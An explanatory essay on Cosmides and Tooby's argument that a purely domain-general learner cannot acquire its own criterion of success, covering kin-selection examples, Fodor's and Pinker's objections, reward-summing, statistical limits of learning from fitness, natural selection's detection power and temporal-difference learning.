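# Whether a general learner can acquire its own criterion of success: the evolutionary-psychology argument and its critics

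## What a learner needs before it can learn

Trial-and-error learning changes what an animal or a machine does based on how earlier attempts turned out. The learner has to try different things and have some way to tell which attempts went better. The second requirement is the basis of a well-known argument by the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. From 1987 on, they held that a mind made only of general learning mechanisms could not have evolved, because it would have had no way to tell success from failure. Philosophers and psychologists have disputed the argument ever since. They disagree about whether a general learner can acquire its own criterion of success or must start with one.

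Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, use the choice between eating fruit and eating feces as an example. Suppose an animal with no preferences tries each once. The fruit tastes sweet and fills its stomach, while the feces taste foul and are followed by cramps a day later. A human observer can immediately judge which meal went better, but the animal cannot unless something in it already treats sweet as better than foul and cramps as worse than no cramps. The smell of feces is not enough to make them the worse choice, since it attracts dung flies. Perfect memory would not help either, because the animal would remember both meals accurately but still have no reason to prefer one.

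### Three things a learner might acquire

Suppose the animal lives near a river where berries grow. It may acquire a model of the world, including where the berries are, when they ripen and how they taste. It may also acquire derived values. The riverbank becomes worth visiting because visits lead to berries, and a path becomes worth remembering because it leads to the riverbank. All of this depends on a preference for sweet mouthfuls over bitter ones, and a further question is whether the animal could acquire that preference too. The preference is a final value, something the animal seeks for its own sake. It belongs to the animal's criterion of success, which is whatever a learner uses to tell better outcomes from worse ones. In a machine, the criterion might be an error signal, a loss or a reward.

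Cosmides and Tooby's argument about success and failure concerns the final criterion, and it allows that animals learn facts and derived values. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) grant that experience greatly enlarges what a person values, partly because people come to value the steps that lead to a goal they already value. They hold only that this process needs some values to start from, and they regard how many it needs as the real open question.

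People often confuse this dispute with the older one between nativists and empiricists. Cain explains in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that nativists and empiricists disagree mainly about where concepts and knowledge come from, so their dispute is mainly about the model of the world. In a classic experiment that Cain describes, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman let four-month-old infants watch a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest, and then placed a block in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen swung through the place where the block should have been than when the block stopped it. Nativists conclude that infants have the concept of a lasting object before they could have learned it. If they are right, evolution has supplied part of the infant's model of the world. The experiment does not test what the infant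 wants or where its wants come from.

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats avoid a food that has made them nauseous but fail to connect nausea with a sound or a light. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* includes this result in its historical account. The result is usually treated as evidence that rats are predisposed to form some associations and not others. But the avoidance also depends on the rats treating nausea as bad, which they did not learn in the experiment.

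Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that this point is neglected because cognitive psychologists have studied how people acquire knowledge far more than how they regulate action. They had made the same complaint in 1987, arguing that a purely general learner might do well enough if it made no difference what one learned, so that discovering the most common letter in English mattered as much to survival as discovering what a hungry tiger does.

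### Domains, priors and fitness

A domain is a class of problems that share a standard of success, such as choosing food or choosing a mate. A domain-general learner applies the same procedures to every kind of content. A domain-specific prior is knowledge, a preference or a procedure for one domain that a learner has before any experience of that domain. The rat's readiness to blame food for nausea and its dislike of nausea are both examples. Every learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. This bias may determine only what the learner believes, not what it seeks.

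Psychologists have used "domain" much more loosely than this. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, found five meanings in a single published definition, among them a body of information, a mechanism, a behavioural response and a problem. They recommend the last, so that a domain is either an adaptive problem, meaning a recurring condition that affected how well ancestors reproduced, or a set of suitably related adaptive problems. They admit that "suitably related" causes a good deal of trouble, and they doubt that one can always draw a firm line between the domain-specific and the domain-general. It is safer to treat the two as ends of a scale, on which a desktop computer is more general than a pocket calculator and a calculator is more general than an abacus.

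Tooby and colleagues offer a test that fits the question of success more closely. Under this test, two areas of life are separate domains if their standards of success could not both develop from the same evolved starting set of values. The test is useful, but it makes it true by definition that different domains have different standards. The substantive claim is then that human life contains many such domains, and that claim needs evidence.

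Fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes. Inclusive fitness is the organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and also through relatives, who carry many of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative shares a given gene with the helper through common descent. Cost and benefit are both measured in reproduction. For full siblings r is one half and for first cousins it is one eighth. Suppose that helping costs the equivalent of one offspring and brings the relative three. For a brother, r × B is 1.5, which exceeds the cost, so selection favours the help. For a cousin it is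 0.375, and selection works against it.

Hamilton's rule specifies which dispositions can spread, but it does not describe a calculation that animals perform. Species may meet it by different means. One may recognize kin by their resemblance to itself, another by early imprinting on the animals it grew up with. But Cosmides and Tooby insist that an animal whose help follows Hamilton's rule must have some way to pick out its relatives, tell close ones from distant ones, and estimate costs and benefits, as well as a decision rule that uses those estimates.

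Fitness and a criterion of success are therefore different things, even though the first explains the second. Natural selection sorts designs by their fitness over many generations, while a criterion of success has to work inside one animal during its lifetime, on signals the animal can detect. Sweetness can serve as a criterion because it accompanied nourishment in past environments. A perceptible cue with that kind of history is called a proxy. The animal seeks the proxy and needs no concept of fitness, and where sugar is plentiful its taste for sweetness may even harm it.

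### "Innate", "domain-specific" and "encapsulated"

Much of the literature on these questions is about modules, and the word has caused a lot of avoidable argument. It tends to be associated with three properties. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 account, a capacity is innate if it develops along an internally determined course that the environment triggers but does not shape. It is domain-specific if it deals with a restricted subject matter. It is informationally encapsulated if, while operating, it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates encapsulation with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

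A capacity can be innate without being specific to one subject matter, and the reverse is also possible. A rule for forming associations between any two events that occur together could be innate and general. Reading is specific to one subject matter, but people have to learn it. Driving may be encapsulated, as Tooby and colleagues remark, but nobody is born with it.

"Innate" is not the opposite of "learned". Cosmides and Tooby point out that every coherent theory of learning, including David Hume's theory of association, assumes some unlearned machinery that does the learning. If we say that people learn to avoid a certain food, we still have to explain what kind of mechanism makes that possible.

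For Fodor, a module is a system that has, to an interesting degree, most of nine features, including speed, automatic operation, domain specificity and innateness. He treated another of the nine, encapsulation, as more or less essential. He found modules in perception and language, but denied that reasoning and decision-making are modular. Cosmides and Tooby use the word in a much weaker sense, for a mechanism that evolved to perform a particular function, regardless of what information it can access. In *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) trace this sense to artificial intelligence, where a module was a program organized to do one job. H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban complain in *Modularity in Cognition* that opponents have criticized the evolutionary view as though it were about Fodor's modules.

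The complaint is fair when applied to the criterion of success, because that part of the argument does not depend on encapsulation. A preference for sweet food can guide an animal's choices even if the rest of its mind can influence the preference.

A related disagreement, harder to settle by fixing definitions, is whether a learner born with knowledge can still be general. Fodor wrote that there can be "perfectly general learning mechanisms that are born knowing a lot". Tooby and colleagues call this statement baffling, because a system born with knowledge is better prepared for worlds where that knowledge is true than for worlds where it is false. Both can be right, since Fodor is describing the learning procedure and Tooby and colleagues are describing the whole system, including its knowledge. Wheeler and Atkinson separate the two explicitly, and their scheme allows a general-purpose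 mechanism that works on domain-specific information. A general learner with built-in preferences would be such a system. It would be a counterexample to the claim that learning mechanisms must be specialized, but not to the claim that something specific must be there at the start.

### From behaviourism to the Standard Social Science Model

Cosmides and Tooby were arguing against a long tradition. Behaviourists, who dominated psychology until the late 1950s, explained learning by conditioning. In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to a signal that regularly precedes something important to it, such as food. In operant conditioning, it repeats actions that have brought a reward. Behaviourists thought the same few processes could explain everything from suckling to the use of advanced technology.

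Behaviourism did have a criterion of success. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, acknowledge that behaviourists kept a few mechanisms with definite content, such as hunger, thirst and sexual motivation, and let them act as rewards. They object that the list was far too short and that psychologists treated it as external to the main process of learning. They cite, for example, work by Harry Harlow and his colleagues, whose infant macaques became attached to cloth figures although they got their milk from a different structure. This is good evidence against the idea that an infant's love for its mother is a conditioned response to food. By itself, it adds one item to the list and does not show how long the list has to be.

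The linguist Noam Chomsky made the most damaging attack on behaviourism, in 1957 and 1959. He set out what a speaker of English must know to produce grammatical sentences and no ungrammatical ones, and concluded that the behaviourists' mechanisms could not supply that knowledge. The formal part of his case rules out only mechanisms that embody a "finite state grammar", which builds a sentence step by step with a fixed number of internal states to keep track of what has gone before. Chomsky proposed instead that children have a specialized language acquisition device.

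Cosmides and Tooby adopted his method, now called learnability analysis. The analyst states a learning procedure in full, gives it only the inputs that are really available, and checks whether it could produce the ability in question. In Tooby and colleagues' version, a procedure fails if it relies on inputs that the environment does not contain, and they count signals of a goal's objective value among these. They turned from grammar to value because, as they concede, the argument from language never produced a consensus. Most people think of grammar as present in the sentences children hear, so an empiricist can always hope that some future general architecture will extract it, and no one can prove that an unspecified future model will fail.

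Tooby and Cosmides named the wider tradition the Standard Social Science Model. As they reconstruct it, the reasoning starts from the fact that infants everywhere are born much alike, while adults differ greatly between societies. Since a constant cannot explain a variable, the argument goes, human nature cannot organize the adult mind. Culture must organize it, and the infant brings little more than crude drives and a general capacity to learn. Tooby and Cosmides accept the premise about infants and reject most of the rest. The Standard Social Science Model is a composite, and they admit that it does not do justice to the differences among hundreds of carefully developed positions. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, one of their main targets, dismissed the blank slate as a view that nobody serious held. They answer that he had only replaced it with blank procedures, treating the mind as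 a general-purpose computer that gets its programs from culture.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that the flexibility defenders often claim for general learning is not enough to make behaviour useful, since a lump of clay is flexible too. Useful flexibility requires three things: something that defines a target, such as finding food; something that works out which response is likely to reach the target in present circumstances; and the ability to carry out that response. Removing constraints on behaviour provides only the last of these.

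Cosmides and Tooby condensed their case in 1994 into three reasons why a purely domain-general mind could not guide behaviour in ways that promote fitness:

1. What counts as fit behaviour differs from one domain to another, so no domain-general criterion of success or failure correlates with fitness.
2. Which actions are adaptive depends on statistical relationships among environment, behaviour and fitness that emerge over many generations, so no individual can observe them in one lifetime.
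3. The number of possible courses of action grows so fast with the complexity of a problem that a system without specific guidance could not search them in time.

Ermer and colleagues argue against the view that the mind has only general mechanisms. They accept that people probably have some fairly general ones, and claim only that these must work alongside specialized mechanisms to produce adaptive behaviour.

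Two of the three reasons concern the criterion of success. The claim about differing standards addresses it directly, and the claim about unobservable relationships explains why an animal could not simply use fitness itself as its criterion. The explosion of possibilities is a separate difficulty, because even a learner with a perfect criterion would face it. Using Tooby and Cosmides's figure of 100 possible actions a minute, there are a trillion possible sequences after six minutes, and a learner that could score any one of them would still not know which to try.

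## Why no single signal of success tracks fitness

Cosmides and Tooby published three versions of their claim that standards of success differ from one domain to another. In 1987 they posed it as a design problem, asking whether anyone could write one decision rule that takes any two courses of action and picks the one that better promotes inclusive fitness. Such a rule needs a variable that the animal can observe and that measures meals, mates and quarrels on one scale. For simplicity, they used the number of grandchildren at the end of life as the measure of inclusive fitness. The rule then becomes "choose whatever will leave more grandchildren", and they concluded that no animal could follow it.

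In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides turned the point into a requirement on any mind that is to do better than chance. It must tell successful performance from unsuccessful performance, and a purely general mind has no built-in rules for doing so task by task. The 1994 version by Cosmides and Tooby starts from trial-and-error learning, which needs some definition of error. Put together, the three versions give this argument:

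1. To learn what to do, a learner needs a criterion that separates success from failure.
2. A purely domain-general learner has no built-in criteria for particular domains, so it must judge everything by one general criterion.
3. The only thing that successful actions in all domains have in common is that they promote fitness.
4. An individual cannot observe how much an action adds to its fitness, so it cannot use fitness as its criterion.
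5. Every cue that an individual can observe tracks fitness in some domains only.
6. Therefore a purely domain-general learner has no criterion that would lead it to behave adaptively across domains, and a mind that contained nothing else could not have evolved.

Cosmides and Tooby also infer that the mind has at least as many specialized mechanisms as there are tasks with different criteria of success, but this inference needs a separate defence.

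### What counts as an error toward a relative

Their main example is the treatment of close relatives. The errors in the table come from their work, and the lessons are what a learner with no prior knowledge of kinship might conclude from each error.

| Situation | Error toward a relative | Lesson a learner might draw | Where the lesson misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Having sex with the relative | Keep away from relatives | Helping |
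| Helping | Withholding help that Hamilton's rule favours | Seek relatives out and stay close | Sex and contagious illness |
| Contagious illness | Infecting the relative | Keep away from relatives | Helping |

The entry for illness follows from the definition of inclusive fitness. Suppose a disease reduces the reproductive success of whoever catches it by the equivalent of half an offspring. Infecting a full sibling then lowers a person's inclusive fitness by a quarter of an offspring, because relatedness is one half, while infecting an unrelated stranger doesn't lower it at all.

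Cosmides and Tooby imagine a general learner that has somehow discovered that sex is necessary for producing children. If it concludes that it should have sex at every opportunity, it will sometimes commit incest, which greatly reduces its fitness. Suppose it then somehow discovers that sex with relatives turns out badly. It could attribute the bad outcome to relatives, to sex or to the combination. If it decides that relatives in general are the problem, it will stop helping its brothers and sisters. If it decides that sex in general is the problem, it will have no children. The combination is the real problem, but the learner can't tell that from the bad outcome alone.

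This shows that a lesson from one situation can mislead in another, but not yet that the learner needs more than one criterion. All three errors in the table are errors because they lower inclusive fitness. A learner that received an accurate report of its fitness after every act could work out the combinations with ordinary statistics. Chess players get roughly this kind of feedback. Giving up a queen wins in some positions and loses in most others, but players can judge both cases by the single standard of winning because they see how the game ends. The table therefore supports the argument only if the animal has no comparable result to learn from.

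Even within one row of the table, the right answer depends on whose fitness is at stake. Cosmides and Tooby describe a woman deciding whether to help her full brother. Selection favours her helping when she loses less than half of what he gains. It favours his pressing for help whenever half of her loss is less than his gain. Their mother is equally related to both, so selection favours her pressing for help whenever the loss is less than the gain. Suppose the sister would lose 1 offspring by helping and the brother would gain 1.5. The sister should refuse, since half of 1.5 is only 0.75, while her brother and mother should both urge her to agree. If the brother would gain only 0.75, the mother should oppose the favour, but he should still ask for it. A signal that tracked "helping correctly" would therefore have to differ from person to person.

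### The commandment and the Talmud

A standard can be correct and still be useless as a guide. Cosmides and Tooby take an example from the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus says that all the law hangs on two commandments, to love God and to love one's neighbour as oneself. They try to apply this as a domain-general decision rule. But the commandments do not settle who owes compensation, or how much, when an ox falls into a neighbour's pit, whether one may work on the Sabbath, or what a man should do when he finds his neighbour in bed with his wife. The Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and commentary, does address such cases, and Cosmides and Tooby suggest that this is why people wrote it. An instruction to maximize inclusive fitness would likewise fail to tell an animal what to do in particular situations.

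The comparison combines the difficulty of working out which action the rule requires with the difficulty of knowing afterwards whether the action fulfilled it. Only the second concerns the criterion of success. A farmer who could not deduce the right payment for an ox might still learn it if an unmistakable sign of approval followed every correct payment and no incorrect one, but animals get no such sign about their fitness.

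The comparison can also be used against Cosmides and Tooby. Rabbis worked out the Talmud's rulings over centuries by arguing about texts and cases, which looks a good deal like general reasoning filling in a general rule. Cosmides and Tooby could fairly answer that the rabbis were extending values they already had, since they already knew that losing an ox is a misfortune and that an injured neighbour has a grievance. The comparison illustrates the gap between a rule and its application, but it doesn't show how much a learner must start with to close that gap.

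### How well the premises hold

The claim that trial-and-error learning needs a definition of error is close to a logical truth, as the choice between fruit and feces illustrates. Cosmides and Tooby also cite artificial intelligence researchers, who had found that trial and error worked only when the system already had a detailed model of the domain, including what counted as an object, a cause and an error. Machines have since learned a great deal about objects and causes from data, but people usually still have to supply the definition of error.

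The premise that a purely general learner must use a single general criterion is true by definition, so it applies to few real opponents. By the 1987 standard, an animal that avoids foul-smelling food already has domain-specific innate knowledge. A learner with even one built-in preference is therefore not purely general, and the argument does not rule it out. The behaviourists, who allowed for hunger and thirst, never proposed a purely general learner in this sense.

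Tooby and Cosmides reply that adding a few drives to a general system is not enough. Such a creature might not die of thirst or hunger within a few days, but nothing in it would lead it to help relatives appropriately, defend its access to a mate or forage efficiently, as animals of many other species do. This may well be right, but it is a different kind of argument from the six steps, which are meant to show that a mind with no built-in values is impossible. Their reply is instead that a mind with only a few would lose out to better-equipped rivals. Definitions cannot settle how badly it would lose, because that depends on which drives it has and how well it learns.

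Apart from fitness, successful actions might have in common that they serve the individual's goals, well-being or the good of society. Cosmides and Tooby reject all three as accounts of what a mental mechanism is for. For example, sexual jealousy may make people miserable and do society no good, but selection would still have favoured it if jealous ancestors left more descendants. They are right about natural selection, because only fitness and chance determine which designs spread. But this does not prevent a learner from using another standard that tracks fitness closely enough for practical purposes.

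The argument rests mainly on its two remaining premises. The first is that an individual cannot observe its fitness in time to learn from it, because the consequences emerge over generations and mix with the effects of everything else that happens in a life. If this is right, the argument depends on whether the individual could learn from some observable cue instead.

Cosmides and Tooby claim that no single cue of success tracks fitness, and they support this mainly with examples. They write that a woman who used her taste in food to choose a mate would choose a very strange mate, and that the qualities that make food nutritious don't make a stretch of savannah a good place to live. The examples make a convincing case against sweetness as a general cue, but the claim is too strong as worded. In 1987 they wrote that a mind made only of general mechanisms would not track fitness at all, and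 in 1994 that no domain-independent criterion correlates with fitness.

Pain is a counterexample to that wording. Burns, falls, bites and blows all hurt, and an animal that avoids pain will usually do better around fire, cliffs, predators and rivals. But incest causes no pain at the time, and a person who lets a cousin go hungry feels none unless that person already has some response to the cousin's distress.

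The defensible version of the premise is that no observable cue correlates with fitness well enough in enough domains. Cosmides and Tooby require only that a proposed mind produce minimally adaptive behaviour in ancestral environments, since our ancestors evidently did. They do not work out how accurate a cue would have to be to meet that standard. Pain and sweetness give no guidance in a wide range of situations, and the premise is plausible, but it has not been proved.

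### Fodor's appeal to truth

Jerry Fodor made the best-known attempt to name a standard of success that applies everywhere. Pinker (2005), in *So how does the mind work*, quotes him as writing that nothing in the evolutionary worldview gives any reason to think that cognition is properly for anything "other than the fixation of true beliefs". In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor attacked the view that the mind consists of many specialized mechanisms. Frankenhuis and Ploeger (2007), in *Evolutionary psychology versus Fodor*, count four arguments for that view in Cosmides and Tooby's work, including one about success and failure that they call "the error argument", and report that Fodor rejected all four.

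In that sentence Fodor describes what cognition is for. He does not quite propose a signal for a learner to use, but his description readily suggests one, which is truth. Truth would be a general criterion, because a belief about ripe berries and a belief about who is whose cousin can be true in the same sense. It would also be at least partly observable, because a learner can check many of its beliefs. Someone who thinks the berries are ripe, for example, can go and look. The counterpart in a machine would be accurate prediction.

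Pinker's first reply is that many human beliefs are systematically false. People tend to think that moving objects naturally come to rest, that they themselves are above average in every desirable trait, and that spirits open to bribery cause good and bad luck. He adds five reasons why selection might favour something other than truth:

- Working out the truth takes time and energy, so a rough answer may be worth more.
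- Every system that generalizes from experience relies on assumptions about the world, and these become false when the world changes.
- People reward and punish each other for their beliefs, so a belief can win allies whether or not it is true.
- Clever and extravagant beliefs advertise the intelligence of those who hold them.
- People lie more convincingly when they believe what they are saying.

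Some of these reasons are stronger objections to truth as a criterion than others. A learner that aims at truth can still stop early to save effort or be misled by an assumption that used to hold. The reasons about allies, display and deception are stronger objections because they describe cases in which the true belief would be the worse one to have. Pinker also concedes that the idea of a mind designed for truth is "not completely wrong", since people have reliable beliefs about the medium-sized objects around them and about what their friends and relatives want.

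In *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, Boudry and Vlerick defend the common-sense assumption behind that concession, that true beliefs guide us through the world better than false ones. They are responding to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who argues that if selection acts only on fitness, we have no reason to trust our own minds. If Boudry and Vlerick are right, truth and fitness go together often enough for accuracy to be a useful aim. Accuracy could even replace several of the separate standards of good performance that Tooby and Cosmides list. For example, they give depth perception its own standard, but accuracy would serve for both judging depth and recognizing faces.

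Truth also fails as a general criterion, however many false beliefs people hold, simply because the same true belief can call for different actions in different situations. Consider a woman who correctly believes that a certain man is her brother. Her belief is equally accurate when she is choosing a sexual partner, when he needs food and when she has a fever, but the right way to treat him differs each time. A learner that scored itself only on the truth of its beliefs would get full marks for knowing that he is her brother, whatever it then did. Cosmides and Tooby also mention a hungry lion, toward which the error is to offer oneself as food. Someone who correctly predicted that the lion would attack, and approached it to test the prediction, would make that error despite having an accurate belief.

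Cosmides and Tooby's general answer is that brains evolved ways of acquiring knowledge because knowledge helps regulate action. In 1987 they had asked how willing a person should be to give up the last food available for feeding their own children. A system that only looks for relationships in the world could learn exactly what would happen to the children and to everyone else, but it would have no standard for preferring one outcome to another. A defender of truth can add desires, so that people act on true beliefs to get what they want. That is a reasonable account of action, but the desires then supply the criterion of success, and the argument is about where those desires come from.

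Fodor might avoid the problem by denying that selection shaped human cognition at all. In *Fodor on Cognition, Modularity, and Adaptationism* (online 2022), Samir Okasha examines four of Fodor's claims. One is that there is no reason to regard human cognition as a Darwinian adaptation. The others concern what we can infer about modules from adaptation, or about adaptation from modules, and whether language is an exception. Pinker reports that Fodor thought small changes in the brain might have produced very large differences between human minds and those of ancestral apes.

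Even if that is so, the error argument still holds, because it requires only that our ancestors behaved well enough to leave descendants, however their minds came about. Fodor himself gave a reason to doubt that luck could provide the right values. He held that a random change in the brain could not plausibly give a creature many true beliefs about particular facts, and compared it to cutting up the Manhattan telephone directory and pairing names with numbers at random. Pinker answers that the same holds for biological mechanisms that happen to suit an environment. It also holds for preferences, since very few animals would survive for long if chance determined which foods, mates and dangers they liked or disliked. An accident might improve an animal's reasoning, but a set of preferences that suits its surroundings in many domains at once needs some other explanation.

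### Pleasure and reward as a single sum

Everyday experience poses a more serious challenge to the argument, because people seem to compare very different things on one scale. They give up a good meal to see a friend, or put up with cold to earn money. Perhaps all of these feed into one quantity, such as pleasure minus pain, and the learner repeats whatever raises the total. Reinforcement learning in machines works this way. After each step the program receives a number, called the reward, and the same learning procedure adjusts the program to increase the sum of these numbers, whether the task is driving or playing cards.

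Cosmides and Tooby's examples suggest that an animal needs a common scale for comparing different kinds of success. They say that a person who needs help should turn to relatives among the first, and that a person with a contagious illness should keep away from them. Someone too weak from a contagious fever to fetch water is in both situations at once, and two separate standards will give incompatible answers. Tooby and Cosmides also list making effective trade-offs among activities as one of the tasks our ancestors had to manage, and making a trade-off requires weighing one kind of success against another.

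A summed signal is therefore a real counterexample to the bare statement that no single signal can track fitness across domains. If the sum contains the right things in the right proportions, it can. But the kin table shows what it must contain. Suppose the reward R for an act toward another person is

R = a × K + b × S + c × H

where K is 1 if the person is a relative and 0 otherwise, S is 1 if the act is sex, H is 1 if the act is helping, and a, b and c are fixed weights. When the act is sex, a relative must score lower than a stranger, so a has to be negative. When the act is helping, at the same cost and benefit, a relative must score higher than a stranger, so a has to be positive. No value of a satisfies both conditions.

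Giving weights to combinations can repair the sum, for instance −10 for sex with a relative, +2 for helping a relative and −3 for close contact with a relative while ill. The signal is still a single number, and the learner that responds to it can still be entirely general. But the formula now needs a separate term for each row of the table and a way to detect who is a relative. All the domain-specific content has moved from the learner into the signal.

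The same is true of pleasure. Saying that people seek food and friendship because both are pleasant does not explain why they are pleasant and eating gravel is not. Something has to determine which things count as pleasant and how much weight each gets. Natural selection could do this over many generations, and a programmer could do it for a machine. A learner might also adjust the weights during its lifetime, but it would then need another criterion of success to tell better weights from worse ones.

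## Delayed and confounded feedback

A learner that could judge every action by its effect on fitness would need no separate weights for sex, kinship and illness. The plainest version of this idea is Cosmides and Tooby's 1987 rule to choose whatever will leave more grandchildren by the end of one's life. The rule roughly describes what selection favours, but no animal can find out which action satisfies it, even when the choice is between fruit and feces.

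### One life and many causes

A woman with no food preferences who tries to follow the rule cannot properly compare fruit with feces. She would have to live twice, changing only her diet, and count her grandchildren each time. If she eats fruit and ends up with five grandchildren, she still does not know that fruit was the better choice. As Cosmides and Tooby remark, for all she knows, feces might be a rich food that would have made her far more fertile. Eating each on alternate days would not help, because she would have only one lifetime total of grandchildren and no way to tell which meals contributed to it.

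Her diet is also only one of thousands of things that affect the total. A drought, an infected cut or a son who drowns may change it more than her meals do. She could instead watch what other people eat and count their grandchildren, but just as many other things affect their totals.

Delay is also a problem, because the learner has to choose her lunch today and the result takes two generations to appear. Taken literally, the rule can't improve any of her choices, because the count is complete only when she dies.

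Some trials also kill the learner. Cosmides and Tooby call this "trial and possibly fatal error", a phrase they borrow from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that stands still in front of a charging tiger will probably die and learn nothing. If it survives, it learns the wrong thing, because standing still has worked every time it has tried it. Cosmides and Tooby propose instead an evolved mechanism that is more likely to mistake a bush for a predator than a predator for a bush, and that narrows the response to fleeing, fighting or hiding.

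Even earlier feedback may not be enough for the learner to identify the cause. In another of their examples, a woman has sex with a close relative, becomes pregnant and loses the baby after a few months. This result takes months instead of generations, and she can hardly miss it. But she may also have slept with unrelated men around the time of conception, and she has eaten, travelled and fallen ill since. She has little reason to blame her relative, who resembles other men in most respects.

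Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of ordinary pregnancies fail and that kinship between the parents doubles this to 30%. Most pregnancies by the relative would still succeed, and some by strangers would fail. A statistician would need about 120 pregnancies of each kind, far more than any woman has, to have a good chance of noticing the difference. The statistician would also have to know in advance to compare pregnancies by kinship.

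The example removes most of the delay but keeps the confounding, so faster feedback alone is not enough. It also departs from the grandchildren rule, because the woman counts the loss of her baby as a bad result. She could derive that from the rule only if she already knew that babies lead to grandchildren.

### How many lives the comparison would take

A simple model gives some idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that the number of children a person has follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 2. The variance, a measure of spread, is then also 2. If each child in turn has a Poisson number of children with the same mean, people have 2 × 2 = 4 grandchildren on average. The variance in grandchildren has one part that comes from each child's luck and another that comes from how many children there are:

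variance = (2 × 2) + (2 × 2²) = 12

The standard deviation is therefore about 3.5, nearly as large as the mean. Almost 18% of people in this model have no grandchildren, by chance alone.

Now let one food raise the mean by 1%, from 4 to 4.04. A researcher assigns people to the two foods at random and tests for a difference in either direction. The test should give a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and should have an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of people needed in each group is

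n = 2 × 12 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.04² ≈ 118,000

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The whole study would need about 236,000 people, and the researcher would have to wait for all their grandchildren. Larger effects are easier to find, because the number falls with the square of the difference. A 10% difference takes about 1,200 people per group, and a food that halved the number of grandchildren would show up with a few dozen.

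This estimate is generous because it assumes random assignment. Outside an experiment, people who eat more fruit may also be richer or live in safer places, and no sample size would remove that bias. But the calculation applies only to a learner whose feedback is the number of grandchildren. An animal that judged its meals by stomach cramps would learn much sooner, and most of these difficulties would shrink. By this estimate, though, it would have no hope of learning from grandchildren that cramps are bad.

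### What selection can detect

In 1994 Cosmides and Tooby argued that natural selection can compare the results of alternative designs in a way that no individual can. It "counts up" those results over millions of individuals and thousands of generations, and they call it omniscient "in this sense".

The core of this claim is sound. Many people carry a genetic variant that inclines them toward fruit, and together they live the parallel lives that the woman lacked. Some carriers drown and others marry well, but over enough carriers these accidents tend to cancel out. In *Natural selection*, a chapter of a textbook on the human genome, Pritchard (2023) defines the fitness of a genotype in this way, as its expected number of offspring averaged over environments, the rest of the genome, and luck. Nothing in the process needs to represent why the variant helps.

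The same textbook shows how unreliable the counting is. Pritchard compares a new mutation to a card counter who has an edge but enters the casino with so little money that a short run of bad luck will probably ruin her before the edge matters. The chance that a strongly favoured mutation "fixes", or spreads until everyone carries it, is about twice the advantage that a single copy gives its carrier. If that advantage is 1%, about 2% of such mutations fix and the other 98% disappear. In one of Pritchard's simulations, where a single copy gave a 0.5% advantage, 11 of 1,000 favourable mutations fixed.

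The successful ones also take a long time. Pritchard gives a formula for the duration of such a spread, in generations:

t = 2 × ln(2N) / s

Here N is the size of the population, and s can be read as the advantage of carrying one copy. With a population of 10,000 and an advantage of 1%, the formula gives about 2,000 generations, or some 50,000 years of human history, during which 20 million people live. Surviving mutations usually spread quickly at first by luck, which the formula ignores, so the true average is noticeably shorter. According to *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, the time can also vary substantially from case to case, even in very large populations.

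Selection has little effect on much smaller advantages. In any finite population, variants also become more or less common by chance, which geneticists call drift. As a rule of thumb, drift nearly overwhelms selection when the advantage multiplied by 2N is less than 1, where N is the population size. For a population of 10,000, that is an advantage below about one part in 20,000. At that threshold, a slightly helpful mutation is 1.6 times as likely to spread to the whole population as one with no effect, and a slightly harmful one is still 0.58 times as likely.

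Selection is still impressively sensitive. The researcher in the food study would need nearly five billion people per group to detect an effect of one part in 20,000. But a study of that size would detect the effect four times out of five, while selection would only make the favored variant somewhat more likely to spread.

Spurious local correlations can mislead selection in one respect, although Cosmides and Tooby also wrote that selection is not confused by them. In what geneticists call hitchhiking, a favoured variant that spreads quickly carries the neighbouring stretch of DNA with it, and variants there become common without having contributed anything. This resembles blaming the wrong man for a lost pregnancy. The effect is limited only because recombination, the reshuffling of DNA between generations, keeps separating variants from their neighbours.

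Selection also responds slowly to changes in the environment. The first known dairy farming began about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. A genetic variant that lets adults digest milk spread through Europe mostly in the past 5,000 years, and its frequency now exceeds 80% in some parts. Its advantage was 2 to 3%, making it one of the most strongly favoured variants in recent human evolution. Complex traits can also change through small shifts in the frequency of many existing variants. This doesn't require any single mutation to spread through the whole population, so preferences could evolve in fewer than 2,000 generations.

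"Omniscient" is therefore too strong a word, even with the qualification, and Cosmides and Tooby's more careful statement of 1987 fits the genetics better. They expected animals to be well adapted to situations that were common and important, reasonably adapted to those that were only one or the other, and not adapted to those that were neither. Selection can easily produce a distaste for feces or for sex with siblings, because the harm is large and the situations recur, but it may not be able to produce fine adjustments for rare situations.

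### Passing value back from later events

An animal cannot use selection's method during its own life, but it does have to cope with delay. Working out which earlier action caused a later outcome is the problem of credit assignment, and computer scientists have a general method for part of it. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, a program does not wait for the final outcome before it learns. It keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation, and whenever it moves to a new situation it corrects the previous estimate:

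V(old) ← V(old) + α × [r + γ × V(new) − V(old)]

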